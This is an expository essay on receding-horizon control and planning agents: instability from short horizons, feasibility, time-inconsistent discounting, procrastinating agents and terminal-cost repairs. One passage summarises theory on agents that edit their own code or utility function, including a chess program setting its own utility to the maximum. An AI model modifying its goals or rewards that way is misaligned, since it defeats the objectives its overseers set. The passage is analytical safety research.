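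In the simulation by Köhler, Zeilinger and Grüne, each step lasts three seconds and the controller mainly minimises the squared error in the levels of the two lower tanks. With a horizon of 14 steps, or 42 seconds, it does not stabilise the desired levels unless it also penalises errors in all four tanks heavily enough.

The upper tanks cause the escalation. Suppose the controller holds both lower tanks exactly at their target levels, but the upper-left tank is slightly too full. It drains too much water into the lower-left tank, so the pump feeding that tank has to slow down. The same pump also feeds the upper-right tank, which now drains less into the lower-right tank. The other pump has to speed up to compensate, and it sends more water to the already overfull upper-left tank. If most of the pumped water goes through the upper tanks, each round of corrections is larger than the last. The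 controller's objective depends almost entirely on the lower levels, which stay on target until a tank overflows or runs dry, or a pump reaches its limit.

Westenbroek and colleagues found signs of the same difficulty in reinforcement learning. They used soft actor-critic, a common method, on a simulated robot arm with a flexible joint and no friction. When the objective penalised the arm's angle, which makes the system minimum-phase, the method quickly learned to stabilise the arm if the control penalty was small. When the objective penalised the motor's angle, which makes the system non-minimum-phase, the method struggled at every control penalty they tried, even with 300,000 samples. These are preliminary simulations of one arm, and the theorems do not cover soft actor-critic.

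### A permitted plan now and none later

A controller with hard limits can fail more abruptly, by reaching a state from which no permitted plan exists. A controller is recursively feasible if finding a permitted plan at one step guarantees that one will exist at the next. Without a terminal constraint, nothing in the planning problem ensures this.

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at its top speed of 6 metres per step. It can change its speed by at most 1 per step, so it needs six steps to stop and covers 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 metres while braking. The controller plans three steps ahead and chooses the plan that takes the car as far as possible without passing the wall.

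At 18 metres, three more steps at full speed would bring the car exactly to the wall. This plan is permitted regardless of the car's speed on arrival, so the controller continues at full speed. At 12 metres, the only permitted plan is to brake as hard as possible, covering 5, 4 and 3 metres. The controller takes the first of these steps and is then 7 metres from the wall at a speed of 5. Even with full braking, the car will cover 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 metres in the next three steps, so no permitted plan is left. The car could have stopped safely if it had begun to brake at 18 metres, but by 12 metres the crash was certain, even though the controller still had a permitted plan.

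The window has to be as long as the car's stopping time, which is six steps here and longer for a faster car. Then the car can still stop after taking the first step of any permitted plan, so the next planning problem also has a solution.

Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann, in *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*, study the general question for linear plants with convex limits, meaning that any mixture of two permitted state-action pairs is also permitted. They call the set of states from which a controller can respect the limits forever the viability kernel. The car left this set when it drove on at 18 metres. If the plant can be stabilised and the stage cost is quadratic, then for any closed region strictly inside the kernel, a long enough horizon keeps the controller feasible and brings the state to the target.

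The horizon may have to grow rapidly near the edge of the kernel, where recovery is slow. In one of their examples, x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), with both x and u between −1 and 1. From x = 1, the only permitted action is u = −1, which keeps x at 1 forever. From just inside the edge, the controller can at most double its distance from the edge at each step, so reaching zero takes 4 steps from 0.9, 7 from 0.99 and 10 from 0.999.

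### The robot that cannot park

A controller can also stop short of its target without ever moving away from it. For example, a robot with two driven wheels can roll forwards and backwards and turn on the spot, but it cannot slide sideways. If it stands directly beside its parking place, facing the correct way, at a sideways distance y, it has to turn, drive, turn back and correct its forward position to get there, as a driver does when parallel parking.

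Let the stage cost be the sum of the squares of five quantities: the forward error, the sideways error y, the heading error θ, the distance driven v and the angle turned. In one step, the robot moves sideways by v sin θ, which is never more than ½(v² + θ²). Moving sideways by a distance d therefore adds at least 2d to the total cost through the driving and heading terms. It also reduces the sideways term from y² to (y − d)², which lowers the cost by less than 2yd at each step and less than 2Nyd over a window of N steps. If y is smaller than 1/N, any manoeuvre raises the total cost, so the best plan is to stand still. The robot is then in the same position at the next step and makes the same plan.

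With N = 10, a robot that is 0.1 units or less to the side stays where it is, and with N = 100, the threshold is still 0.01 units. A longer horizon shrinks this zone, but no finite horizon removes it. Müller and Worthmann (2017) showed in *Quadratic costs do not always work in MPC* that for such systems there may be no finite horizon at which a quadratic cost guarantees arrival. An infinite horizon would avoid this problem because the cost of parking is incurred once, while the cost of a sideways error accumulates forever.

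The fault lies in how the cost function measures distance. Squaring the position error treats a robot 10 centimetres to the side of its target the same as one 10 centimetres behind it, though the robot can roll forward but not sideways. The University of Stuttgart's *Optimal Control of Nonholonomic and Underactuated Systems* explains this geometrically: the relevant distance is along paths the vehicle can follow. *Model Predictive Control of Nonholonomic Mobile Robots without Stabilizing Constraints and Costs*, by Worthmann, Mehrez and colleagues, replaces the squared errors with a cost function fitted to the robot's motion and proves that the robot then reaches the target if the planning horizon is long enough.

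### Why many industrial controllers work anyway

Chen (2020), in *Model Predictive Control with and without Terminal Weight*, writes that most receding-horizon controllers used in engineering have no terminal cost, and that early methods without one were quite successful in practice. The overview by Köhler and colleagues reports the same for the process industry, and adds that many robotics experiments also omit terminal costs and constraints.

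The examples above suggest that this often works because the closed loop becomes unstable only under particular conditions. The plant must either be unstable without control or first respond in the wrong direction, and the horizon must be short for that plant. In the second case, the control penalty must also be small. If a plant settles by itself, a large enough control penalty gives a stable closed loop at any horizon, though the response becomes slower. Engineers also adjust the horizon until the controller works well, and Chen notes that a longer horizon often stabilises a plant that a shorter one could not.

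Designers have practical reasons to leave out the terminal cost. A suitable one is hard to calculate for a complicated plant, and a cautious designer may set it so high that it outweighs the stage costs. Chen considers it impossible to find one for air traffic control or autonomous driving. Stability proofs that don't use a terminal cost tend to require impractically long planning windows. Köhler and Allgöwer (2021) calculate in *Stability and performance in MPC using a finite-tail cost* that, for the four tanks, one such proof guarantees stability only when the window exceeds 600 steps, or half an hour for a controller that acts every three seconds.

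A good record in use is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, however, because engineers retune or remove controllers that oscillate in testing, and those that remain have been shown to work only under the conditions they have met. The mass-spring chain would have passed a short test. *MPC-based motion planning for non-holonomic systems* (2025) reports that application papers in mobile robotics rely mainly on empirical results, and that comparatively little work has examined when the robot is certain to reach its target.

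## How can an agent put off its goal for ever?

The robot that cannot park stands still because it plans to stand still. An agent can also fail to reach its goal when every plan it makes would reach it, if it postpones the goal each time it replans. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) gives an example that is simple enough to follow step by step.

### An offer that keeps improving

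The agent can collect a single reward at any step it chooses. The reward is worth t/(t+1) at step t, so it is worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 3/4 at step 3. The agent gets no other reward, before or after collecting this one.

Suppose the agent adds up the rewards of the present step and the next one and ignores everything later. At step 1 it can have a reward of 1/2 now or 2/3 at step 2, so it waits, intending to collect at step 2. At step 2 the choice is between 2/3 now and 3/4 at step 3, so it waits again. It makes the same choice at every later step and never receives anything. Waiting scores strictly higher every time, so there is never a tie.

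A longer window only moves the planned collection to a later step. With N = 100, the agent plans at step 1 to collect 100/101 at step 100, and at step 2 it plans to collect 101/102 at step 101. An agent that considers only the present step would collect 1/2 immediately, so extending its window from one step to two reduces its total from 1/2 to 0. Using the correct value for the final state in the window doesn't help either. Without discounting, an uncollected reward is worth 1, because the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes by waiting. This is more than it can collect at any step, so it always waits.

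An agent with a fixed end date does collect its reward. If it has ten steps in total, it plans to take a reward of 10/11 at step 10, and it keeps to this plan each time it replans.

An agent also collects if it discounts geometrically, by a constant factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. Waiting from step t to step t+1 increases the reward by a fraction 1/(t(t+2)), which shrinks quickly, while the discount removes the same share at every step. With γ = 0.9 the agent collects 3/4 at step 3, and with γ = 0.999 it collects 31/32 at step 31. It keeps to its plan along the way because each step forward brings all the remaining rewards one step closer, which raises their scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

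### When plans stay the same

Lattimore and Hutter turn this last observation into a theorem. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent, at step k, gives to a reward at step t. A discount rule is time-consistent if, in every possible task, the plans that are best by the weights of step 1 are also best by the weights of every later step. This is the case exactly when

> d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for every t ≥ k, where α(k) is a positive number.

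In words, the agent may rescale its weights on the remaining steps as time passes, but only by the same factor for all of them. The table compares the agent's weights on steps 2 to 5 at step 1 with its weights on the same steps at step 2.

| Discount rule | Weights at step 1 | Weights at step 2 | Common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant window of two steps | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | None |
| Fixed end date after step 4 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
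| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 0.90, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 | 1, 0.90, 0.81, 0.73 | 1.11 |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + delay) | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | None |
| Power, 1/t² | 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 | 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 | 1 |

One direction of the proof is short. If the weights at step k are α(k) times the original ones, every remaining plan's score is also multiplied by α(k). Because α(k) is positive, the plan that scored highest still does.

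For the other direction, suppose that no common factor exists. Then there are two future steps, t₁ and a later t₂, whose relative weight changes. Let a be the weight of t₂ divided by that of t₁ as seen at step 1, and let b be the same ratio as seen at step k. Now offer the agent a reward of r at t₁ or a reward of 1 at t₂. It prefers the earlier reward if r is greater than the ratio and the later one if r is smaller. Choose r halfway between a and b, and the agent prefers one reward at step 1 and the other at step k. (Steps with a weight of zero need a separate but similar argument.)

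With the hyperbolic weights in the table, the ratio for steps 2 and 3 is 2/3 at step 1 and 1/2 at step 2, so r is 7/12. At step 1 the agent scores the earlier reward at 0.29 and the later one at 0.33, so it plans to wait. At step 2 the scores are 0.58 and 0.50, so it takes the earlier reward. With the two-step window, the ratio changes from 0 to 1 when step 3 enters the window, as in the improving offer.

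The theorem guarantees only that some task will make an inconsistent agent change its plan. In many other tasks the same agent may carry out every plan it makes.

### Delay and calendar date

The economist Robert Strotz had studied the same question for a consumer who spreads a fixed stock over time. The crucial distinction in Strotz (1955), *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, is between weights that depend on the delay and weights that depend on the calendar date. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because the date is only a week away or because it is a birthday. The first reason grows stronger as the date approaches, while the second doesn't change. A planning window of constant length makes the weights depend on delay, whereas a fixed end date makes them depend on the calendar.

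Strotz showed that if the weights depend only on delay, geometric discounting alone is consistent. The result follows from the theorem in a few lines. Let w(j) be the weight on a reward j steps away. At step 1, a reward at step t is t − 1 steps away, and at step 2 it is t − 2 steps away. Consistency requires a constant α such that

> w(t − 2) = α · w(t − 1) for every t ≥ 2.

Each weight is therefore the previous one divided by α. Writing γ for 1/α gives w(j) = w(0) · γʲ, which is geometric discounting. Strotz explained that someone deciding in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 must give the two years the same relative importance as they will in 1957.

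Many more rules are consistent if the weights can depend on the date or the agent's age. An agent can start with any weights, provided that it keeps them. For example, power discounting gives step t a weight of 1/t² or a similar power. An agent that uses it looks further ahead as it grows older, and planned to do so from the start.

Real planners often combine geometric discounting with a window of N steps. The theorem implies that this combination is inconsistent, but Lattimore and Hutter prove that the harm is limited. The loss, measured by the agent's weights at step 1, is at most the sum of the changes in its weights from each step to the next. For a discounted window, that sum is roughly the weight that geometric discounting without the cutoff would give to steps N to 2N. With γ = 0.9, N = 50 and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most about 0.05, while the most that any agent could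 earn is 9. In the improving offer, a discount of 0.9 is enough to stop even the two-step agent from delaying for ever, and it collects 3/4 at step 3.

### A simulated procrastinator

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that put off a large reward for a whole simulation. At each of 200 steps, the agent could take one of two actions. One gave it 4 points immediately and returned it to its starting state. The other moved it one state forward and gave it nothing, except that the sixth forward move in a row gave it 1,000 points. Going forward every time earns 33,000 points in total, while taking the small reward earns 792.

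The agent knew the environment exactly. It planned ten steps ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of each action by simulating many possible continuations. It ran 10,000 simulations per decision. It weighted rewards hyperbolically, by 1/(1 + κ × delay), and the experimenters varied κ from 1 to 3.

At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 points once more, then make six forward moves to the large reward, and use the last three steps for small rewards. It planned again each time it took the 4 points, so it kept taking them and never reached the large reward. After 200 steps it had 792 points, no more than an agent with no interest in the large reward. Lamont and colleagues report in the conference version of the paper that the agent went for the large reward at lower values of κ, and planned to keep taking the small one at higher values.

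The weights alone do not explain why this happened at κ = 1.8. Under the stated formula, with the immediate step undiscounted, leaving at once scores about 101 and waiting one step scores about 90. An exact planner would have left immediately, so the approximate search or some detail of the program probably contributed. The mechanism does work with exact planning at κ = 10. There, an exact ten-step planner scores waiting one step at 20.5 and leaving now at 19.8, so it makes the same plan as the simulated agent and repeats it for ever.

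The experiment also doesn't test a constant window, because hyperbolic discounting causes delay for a different reason. The hyperbolic agent stays for an immediate reward, whereas the two-step agent in the improving offer gives one up for a better reward that has just come into view. An agent can have one fault without the other. One that weights rewards by 1/(1 + delay) would accept the improving offer at once. An undiscounted ten-step planner in the simulated environment would score 1,016 whether it set off now or up to four steps later, so it would stay only if it broke ties badly.

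An agent could keep to its plans and still be short-sighted. Agents with geometric discounting and γ of 0.4 or less kept to their plans but earned 792 points, while those with γ of 0.6 or more earned 33,000. An agent with power discounting took small rewards for about 100 steps, gradually turned to the large one and finished with 15,412. Its behaviour changed a great deal, but Lamont and colleagues detected no departure from its plans.

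### Agents that foresee the change

All these agents are naive, in the economists' sense that they expect to carry out plans they will later abandon. Strotz described two strategies for a person who foresees this problem. *Precommitment* means restricting one's later choices, as Odysseus did by having his crew tie him to the mast. *Consistent planning* means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. Economists call an agent that plans this way sophisticated.

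Lattimore and Hutter give an example with two decisions. At step 1, the agent can take a reward of 4 and finish, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, then at step 2 it can take 3 and finish, or take 1 and receive 3 at step 3. At step 1, it weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it weights rewards at the remaining two steps by 3 and 1.

| Agent | Behaviour | Rewards | Score by the weights of step 1 |
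|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Continues, planning to wait for the last reward, but takes 3 at step 2 | 1, 3 | 5 |
| Sophisticated | Takes 4 and finishes | 4 | 8 |
| Precommitting | Continues and makes itself wait at step 2 | 1, 1, 3 | 9, less the cost of precommitment |

The naive agent expects 9 and gets 5. The sophisticated agent works backwards. At step 2 it would score 9 for taking the 3 and only 6 for waiting, so continuing would lead to 5. It therefore takes the 4. If it can bind its later choices, it will give up anything up to 1 to do so.

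Working backwards treats the agent at each moment as a separate player who has its own preferences and controls one move. The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing its own move, given what later players will do. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such equilibrium exists for every discount rule and task that meet their technical conditions, even if the task never ends.

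There may be several equilibria, however. With a two-step window, the improving offer has two. The agent should wait if it will collect at the next step, and otherwise collect now. So it either collects at odd steps and receives 1/2 at step 1, or collects at even steps and receives 2/3 at step 2. By the same reasoning, a window of N steps has N equilibria, the best of which gives a reward of N/(N+1). A sophisticated agent with a ten-step window can thus do as well as an agent that exists for only ten steps, while a naive agent with the same window gets nothing.

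The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will follow. The agent at step 1 could choose the one it likes best, but it needs its successors to follow it too, and it must know exactly how its weights will change. Lattimore and Hutter see the lack of a unique equilibrium as another reason to use consistent discounting.

Precommitment avoids this difficulty but has its own drawbacks. Strotz had his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, though he could have earned interest on the difference. He thought that people would bind themselves far more often if they were certain of their future tastes and opportunities. When the future is uncertain, an agent may later have good reasons to change its plan, and a binding commitment prevents those changes as well as the bad ones.

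### Rewriting the later self

A program that can edit its own code can precommit very directly. In the example with two decisions, it could replace the weights it would otherwise use at step 2 (3 and 1) with its present weights (1 and 2), so that it would wait at step 2 and reach the score of 9. In the improving offer, a two-step agent that predicts endless waiting could program itself to collect at step 2. A naive agent would have no reason to make either change, because it already expects to behave that way.

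Such an edit serves the agent's current preferences, however short-sighted they are. The two-step agent could program itself to collect 99/100 at step 99, but it would settle for 2/3 because at step 1 it gives no weight to step 99.

Most theoretical work on self-modification reaches the opposite conclusion, that an agent will leave its goals alone. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concludes that an agent will not choose to change its utility function (the rule by which it scores outcomes) or its discounting. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) finds that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates how a change would affect its later choices and judges the resulting future by its current utility function.

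They illustrate the danger with a chess program that finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to the maximum. The change scores perfectly if the program evaluates the future with the new utility function, but poorly if it uses the current one and predicts that it would stop trying to win.

Everitt and colleagues assume geometric discounting, under which the later agent ranks the remaining plans as the present one does. With a constant window, the two rankings no longer always agree, and the same two conditions can then give the agent a reason to modify itself. It anticipates that its unmodified successor will abandon the plan, and it judges by its current weights that it would do better to preserve its present preferences by changing the rule that produced them.

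### The horizon of AIXI

Even an agent with unlimited computing power must have some rule for how far to look ahead. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) proposes AIXI as a mathematical ideal of intelligence. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it exactly. Hutter calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model.

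Hutter considers several ways to set the horizon. A fixed lifetime gives the right behaviour if the lifetime is known, but it usually isn't. Geometric discounting can represent a constant chance of ending after each step, and AI agents could also be designed to end this way. But somebody has to choose the discount factor γ, which sets a time scale of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The horizon could also grow with the agent's age. Hutter remarks that people of age k seldom plan more than about k years ahead.

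He treats a horizon at some multiple of the agent's age as roughly equivalent to power discounting, but the two differ sharply in the improving offer. An agent that counts all rewards equally up to twice its age always finds a better reward near the end of its window, so it never collects. Under power discounting with weights of 1/t², the agent collects at step 1.

Hutter shows that an agent with an infinite horizon, which avoids the need to choose an arbitrary length, can put off its reward for ever. Suppose an agent can take l days of holiday after working for √l days in a row, and receives a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and nothing for work. If it has 110 days to live, its best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The initial period of work grows without limit as the lifetime does, so an immortal agent works for ever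 and receives nothing. If it instead kept repeating two days of work and four of holiday, it would average a reward of two-thirds per day.

This agent never changes its plan, so time inconsistency does not cause its failure. Like the two-step agent, it faces a task in which a later reward is always better and no deadline forces a decision. Hutter was unsure whether the horizon would matter little once it was large enough, or would be a central problem for planning in any AI system.

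### How often do rewards have this shape?

Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious time inconsistency seems rare among game programs, even though many search to a fixed depth. They presume that most strategic games lack the reward structure that would cause it. Hutter's analysis of AIXI supports this for games in which the reward comes at the end. If a task consists of independent episodes of limited length, such as a series of chess games, every horizon at least as long as an episode leads to the same actions. The observation holds better for gains than for losses, since the horizon effect made real chess programs repeatedly postpone a loss.

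An agent that waits for a larger reward can postpone its goal for ever only if it can always wait, the reward keeps growing, and each increase exceeds the penalty for waiting. The improving offer meets the last condition only because waiting has no penalty. If each step of waiting carried a penalty of 0.01, the two-step agent would collect 9/10 at step 9, because the next increase is smaller than the penalty. A small time penalty would therefore prevent endless postponement in many tasks where returns diminish.

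A fixed penalty for each step of waiting would not protect an agent whose reward grows by a constant percentage, because the penalty soon becomes negligible beside the growth. Suppose a forest's owner can fell it only once, and the timber grows by 20% a step. An owner who plans two or more steps ahead without discounting will wait forever. Even geometric discounting fails if γ is above 0.83, because the timber grows faster than the discount reduces its value. Lattimore and Hutter exclude this case by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Real forests eventually stop growing, but a planner whose model extends the growth indefinitely will not account for that.

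## What repairs are proved to work?

Control theorists have proved that several repairs prevent these failures under stated conditions. Most of the repairs restrict the state in which a plan may end or assign that state a value. One lengthens the planning window instead. Each repair requires more design work or computing time, or reduces performance.

### Ending every plan somewhere safe

The best-established repair combines a terminal constraint with a terminal cost. The designer starts with a fallback controller, a simple rule κ that could take over where the plan ends. In the standard form that Köhler and colleagues give, the terminal set T and the terminal cost F must satisfy three conditions for every state x in T:

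- The fallback action κ(x) breaks no limit.
- It leads to a state that is also in T.
- F falls by at least the cost of the step: F(f(x, κ(x))) ≤ F(x) − ℓ(x, κ(x)).

F(x) is then at least the cost of following the fallback forever. The stage cost must also be zero at the target and positive everywhere else.

The proof compares two consecutive plans. Let J(x(0)) be the cost of the best plan from x(0), which ends at some x(N) in T. The planner carries out the first action, pays ℓ(x(0), u(0)) and arrives at x(1), as the model predicted. It can now put together a new plan without any search, by dropping the first action of the old plan and appending the fallback action at x(N). This plan respects the limits and ends in T, so the planner never runs out of permitted plans. It costs

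> J(x(0)) − ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + [ ℓ(x(N), κ(x(N))) + F(f(x(N), κ(x(N)))) − F(x(N)) ].

The bracket is zero or negative, because F falls by at least the cost of the fallback step. The best plan from x(1) costs no more than this one, so

> J(x(1)) ≤ J(x(0)) − ℓ(x(0), u(0)).

At every step, the optimal cost falls by at least the stage cost of that step. It cannot fall below zero, so the stage costs add up to at most J(x(0)) over an infinite run, and they shrink towards zero. Only the target has a stage cost of zero, so the state approaches the target. Control theorists call a quantity that keeps falling in this way a Lyapunov function.

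The proof would fail for the improving offer, where waiting has zero stage cost. The agent could wait forever, collect nothing, and still satisfy the inequality, so the stage cost has to be positive away from the target.

The argument only requires the plan chosen at each step to be at least as good as the old plan with the fallback appended. Köhler and colleagues note that most of the guarantees therefore hold even when the search doesn't find the best plan.

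In the system x(k+1) = 3x(k) + u(k), with stage cost x² + u², planners with windows of one or two steps diverged. The state and input have no limits, so T can contain every state and only F matters. If F is Wx², a suitable fallback exists exactly when W is at least 9.11, because 9.11x² is the lowest possible cost from state x over an endless horizon. The simplest fallback moves the state to zero in one step, which costs x² + 9x², so W = 10 is enough. The table shows a one-step planner with different values of W.

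| Terminal weight W | Factor by which x changes per step | Total cost from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Unlimited |
| 3 | 0.75 | 13.86 |
| 9.11 | 0.30 | 9.11 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 9.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 9.98 |

With W = 10, the first plan from x = 1 has a cost of 9.18. The first step accounts for 8.44 of that and brings the system to x = 0.27, where the best plan has a cost of 0.68. Without a terminal cost, the two-step planner's optimal cost instead rises from 5.5 to 12.4 after one step. The weight of 3 also gives a stable loop, though the proof doesn't cover it, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In this system, a weight more than a hundred times too large adds only about 10% to the total cost.

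For the car that drove into a wall, T is the set of states from which full braking stops the car in time. Stopping from speed v takes v(v − 1)/2 metres. With this constraint, the three-step planner starts to brake at 18 metres, the last moment at which it can still stop. Even a one-step window would be enough, whereas without the constraint the window had to cover all six steps of braking.

*A Quasi-Infinite Horizon Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Scheme with Guaranteed Stability* (Chen and Allgöwer, 1998) gives the now-classical method for nonlinear plants. The designer approximates the plant near the target by a linear one and chooses a linear feedback rule that stabilises it. Solving a matrix equation then gives a quadratic F that bounds the infinite-horizon cost, with a margin for the approximation error. The designer shrinks T until the feedback respects the input limits and the error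 stays within the margin. The feedback rule is used only to calculate F and T in advance, and the controller never applies it. Some earlier schemes instead required every plan to end exactly at the target, which for a nonlinear plant would take a computer infinitely many iterations to achieve.

The recipe works only if the plant's linear approximation can be stabilised, which rules out cars and the robot that could not park. Chen and Allgöwer also warn that T can be extremely small. Every plan has to reach T within the window, so a small T requires a long window or fewer permitted starting states. For example, if the push in the tripling system is limited to 1 in either direction, no controller can bring the state back from ½ or beyond. The fallback that pushes straight to zero works up to ⅓, so T runs from −⅓ to ⅓. A one-step planner can then start from anywhere up to 0.444, a two-step planner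 from 0.481 and a three-step planner from 0.494.

### A window long enough to need no terminal cost

A designer can avoid this work by leaving the end of the plan free and lengthening the window. The necessary length depends on how much it costs to bring the system under control. A system is cost-controllable with constant γ if, for every state x and every N,

> J_N(x) ≤ γ · ℓ_min(x),

where J_N(x) is the cost of the best N-step plan without a terminal cost and ℓ_min(x) is the lowest possible cost of a single step from x. In the tripling system, ℓ_min(x) is x² and J_N(x) never exceeds 9.11x², so γ is 9.11.

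A rough proof shows why a long window works. The N stage costs of a plan add up to at most γ · ℓ_min(x), so the smallest is at most γ · ℓ_min(x)/N. A new plan starting from the state at that step costs at most γ times that stage cost, and so at most γ² · ℓ_min(x)/N. After taking the first action, the planner could follow the old plan to that state and then switch to the new one. If N is greater than γ², the new plan costs less than the first action did, so the optimal cost falls and the previous argument applies.

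Later proofs use more of the structure of optimal plans. Köhler and colleagues trace the bound from about γ² in 2005 to 2γ ln γ in 2008 and γ ln γ in 2010. The exact form of the last one comes from Grüne, Pannek and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon*:

> N ≥ 2 + ln(γ − 1) / (ln γ − ln(γ − 1)).

For the tripling system, the successive bounds are about 83, 40 and 20 steps. The exact formula gives slightly more than 20, so the guarantee begins at a window of N = 21 steps, although three steps are enough in practice. The same method guarantees a cost within 10% of the optimum from N = 40, while the three-step planner comes within 4%.

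The gap arises because the bound has to hold for every system with the same γ. Grüne and colleagues report that the criterion is tight, meaning that wherever it fails, some system with the same controllability properties is unstable. A designer who knows only γ therefore cannot safely use a shorter window, even though a calculation using the whole system shows that three steps are enough.

Changing the stage cost can shorten the guaranteed window. In the tripling system, lowering the control penalty from 1 to 0.1 reduces γ from 9.11 to 1.85 and the bound from 21 steps to 2. However, the planner then minimises a different cost and applies stronger control than its owner may want.

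If γ does not exist, as with the robot that cannot park, the bound gives no guarantee for any window. When the robot is close enough to its parking place to stand still for the whole window, the ratio of J_N to ℓ_min is N, so no constant bounds the ratio for every window length.

*On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) combines a long window with a terminal cost that needs no separate design. It splits the window into N ordinary steps and a tail of M further steps, and multiplies the costs in the tail by a weight λ. Suppose that, near the target, the optimal cost of an M-step planner working alone falls at each step by at least a fraction α of that step's cost. Setting λ to 1/α makes the weighted cost fall by at least the step's full cost, so the tail meets the condition on F.

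In the tripling system, a three-step tail has an α of 0.91. With a weight of 1.1, the tail acts like a terminal weight of 9.5, above the required 9.11. Adding one ordinary step gives a four-step window that is proved to work, compared with 21 steps from the general bound.

The scheme also needs no terminal constraint. Perez and colleagues show that if the ordinary part of the best plan ends outside the safe region near the target, it has never entered that region. The total cost of such a plan is therefore at least a minimum cost d for each of its N steps, plus a large weighted cost for the tail. If a state has any plan with a total cost below this bound, the ordinary part of its best plan must end in the safe region.

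The example has two state variables, one of which doubles at each step without control, and it certifies stability with N = 10 and M = 6. Raising the weight λ enlarges the certified set of starting states but weakens the guarantee on cost, which is at most λ times the optimum. At the smallest permitted λ, 1.31, the cost is at most 31% above the optimum. At 10,000, the largest λ in the example, the certified set is much bigger but the limit on cost is almost meaningless.

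### Putting a price on what is left

A plant run for profit may have no target state to approach, so the planner needs to assign a value to whatever is left at the end of its plan. For the stock that grows by 20% a step, with a reward of log c for consuming c, let the terminal value of a stock x be w log x. With k steps left and a current stock of x, the best consumption is x/(k + w), so the terminal value has the same effect on consumption as w extra steps. A five-step planner that replans at every step therefore always consumes x/(5 + w).

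| w | Share of the stock consumed per step | Change in the stock per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | −4% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 0 |
| 5 | 10% | +8% |
| 45 | 2% | +17.6% |

The repair adds no computing time, but somebody has to choose w. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, w can be derived from theory. A one-step planner needs w = 9, which makes it consume a tenth of the stock, the optimal amount for the endless problem. Without discounting, the endless sum of rewards has no finite maximum, so the choice of w depends on how much the owner wants to leave for later.

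Operators of hydroelectric plants call this shadow price of the water in the reservoir the water value. They release water when it would earn more than the water value today and hold it back otherwise.

PyPSA's *Water Values for Long-Duration Storage Operation* applies the idea to hydrogen. Its model covers one year in three-hour steps, with wind, solar and gas plants and a 2,000 GWh hydrogen store that starts a quarter full. When the whole year is planned at once, gas fuel costs about €1,160 million, and the store stays well filled over the summer to cover winter shortages. The hydrogen price in this solution is the value of one more stored unit at each moment. The example then sets up 15-day planning windows. A July window contains no winter, so saving hydrogen brings no benefit in the plan unless the hydrogen left at the end is given a value. Values from the full-year solution depend on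 perfect knowledge of that year's weather, however, and an operator without it has to estimate them.

Giving each unit left at the end of the planning window a fixed value is sometimes enough to repair the planner. In the fish-harvest problem, an extra unit of fish at the best steady state was worth about 1.27. If the planner credits each unit left in the water with that amount, it has no reason to overfish at the end. Its best plan for a window of any length is then to move to a density of 2.75 as fast as it can and stay there. With a window of 0.1, this raises long-run profit from about 2.6 to 5.1 per unit of time.

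Grüne and Zanon (2026), in *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs*, explain when such linear terminal costs work in general. If there is no terminal constraint, the slope of the terminal cost at the best steady state has to match the shadow price there. Otherwise the closed loop settles near the steady state but not on it. Calculating the steady state also gives the designer this slope, with almost no extra work. A linear terminal cost alone may not keep the system at the steady state, so Grüne and Zanon add a penalty that grows with distance from it, such as a multiple of the squared distance, and suggest finding a large enough multiple by simulation.

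Their example of what happens without a terminal cost is the system x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) with a stage cost of u². This cost does not depend on the state, so the best plan is always u = 0, and the state doubles at every step however long the planning window is. Limits on the state would keep it from growing without bound, but it would then settle at a distance from zero that grows with the permitted range.

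A very small terminal cost, such as 0.01x², repairs this system if the window is long enough. Each step of doing nothing multiplies this penalty by 4, so a planner with a long enough window acts to reduce it. With a 4-step window the state still grows by 31% a step, but with a 5-step window it shrinks by 16% a step, and with a very long window it halves each step.

Terminal ingredients (the terminal cost, the terminal constraint and the fallback behind them) can also guarantee a profit without making the plant settle anywhere. Let ℓ̄ be the cost per step of the best steady state, and require every plan to end in that state. After one step, the planner can drop the first action and append one more step at the steady state, which costs ℓ̄. Therefore

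> J(x(1)) ≤ J(x(0)) − ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ℓ̄.

Adding up these inequalities over K steps and dividing by K gives

> average cost per step ≤ ℓ̄ + (J(x(0)) − J(x(K))) / K.

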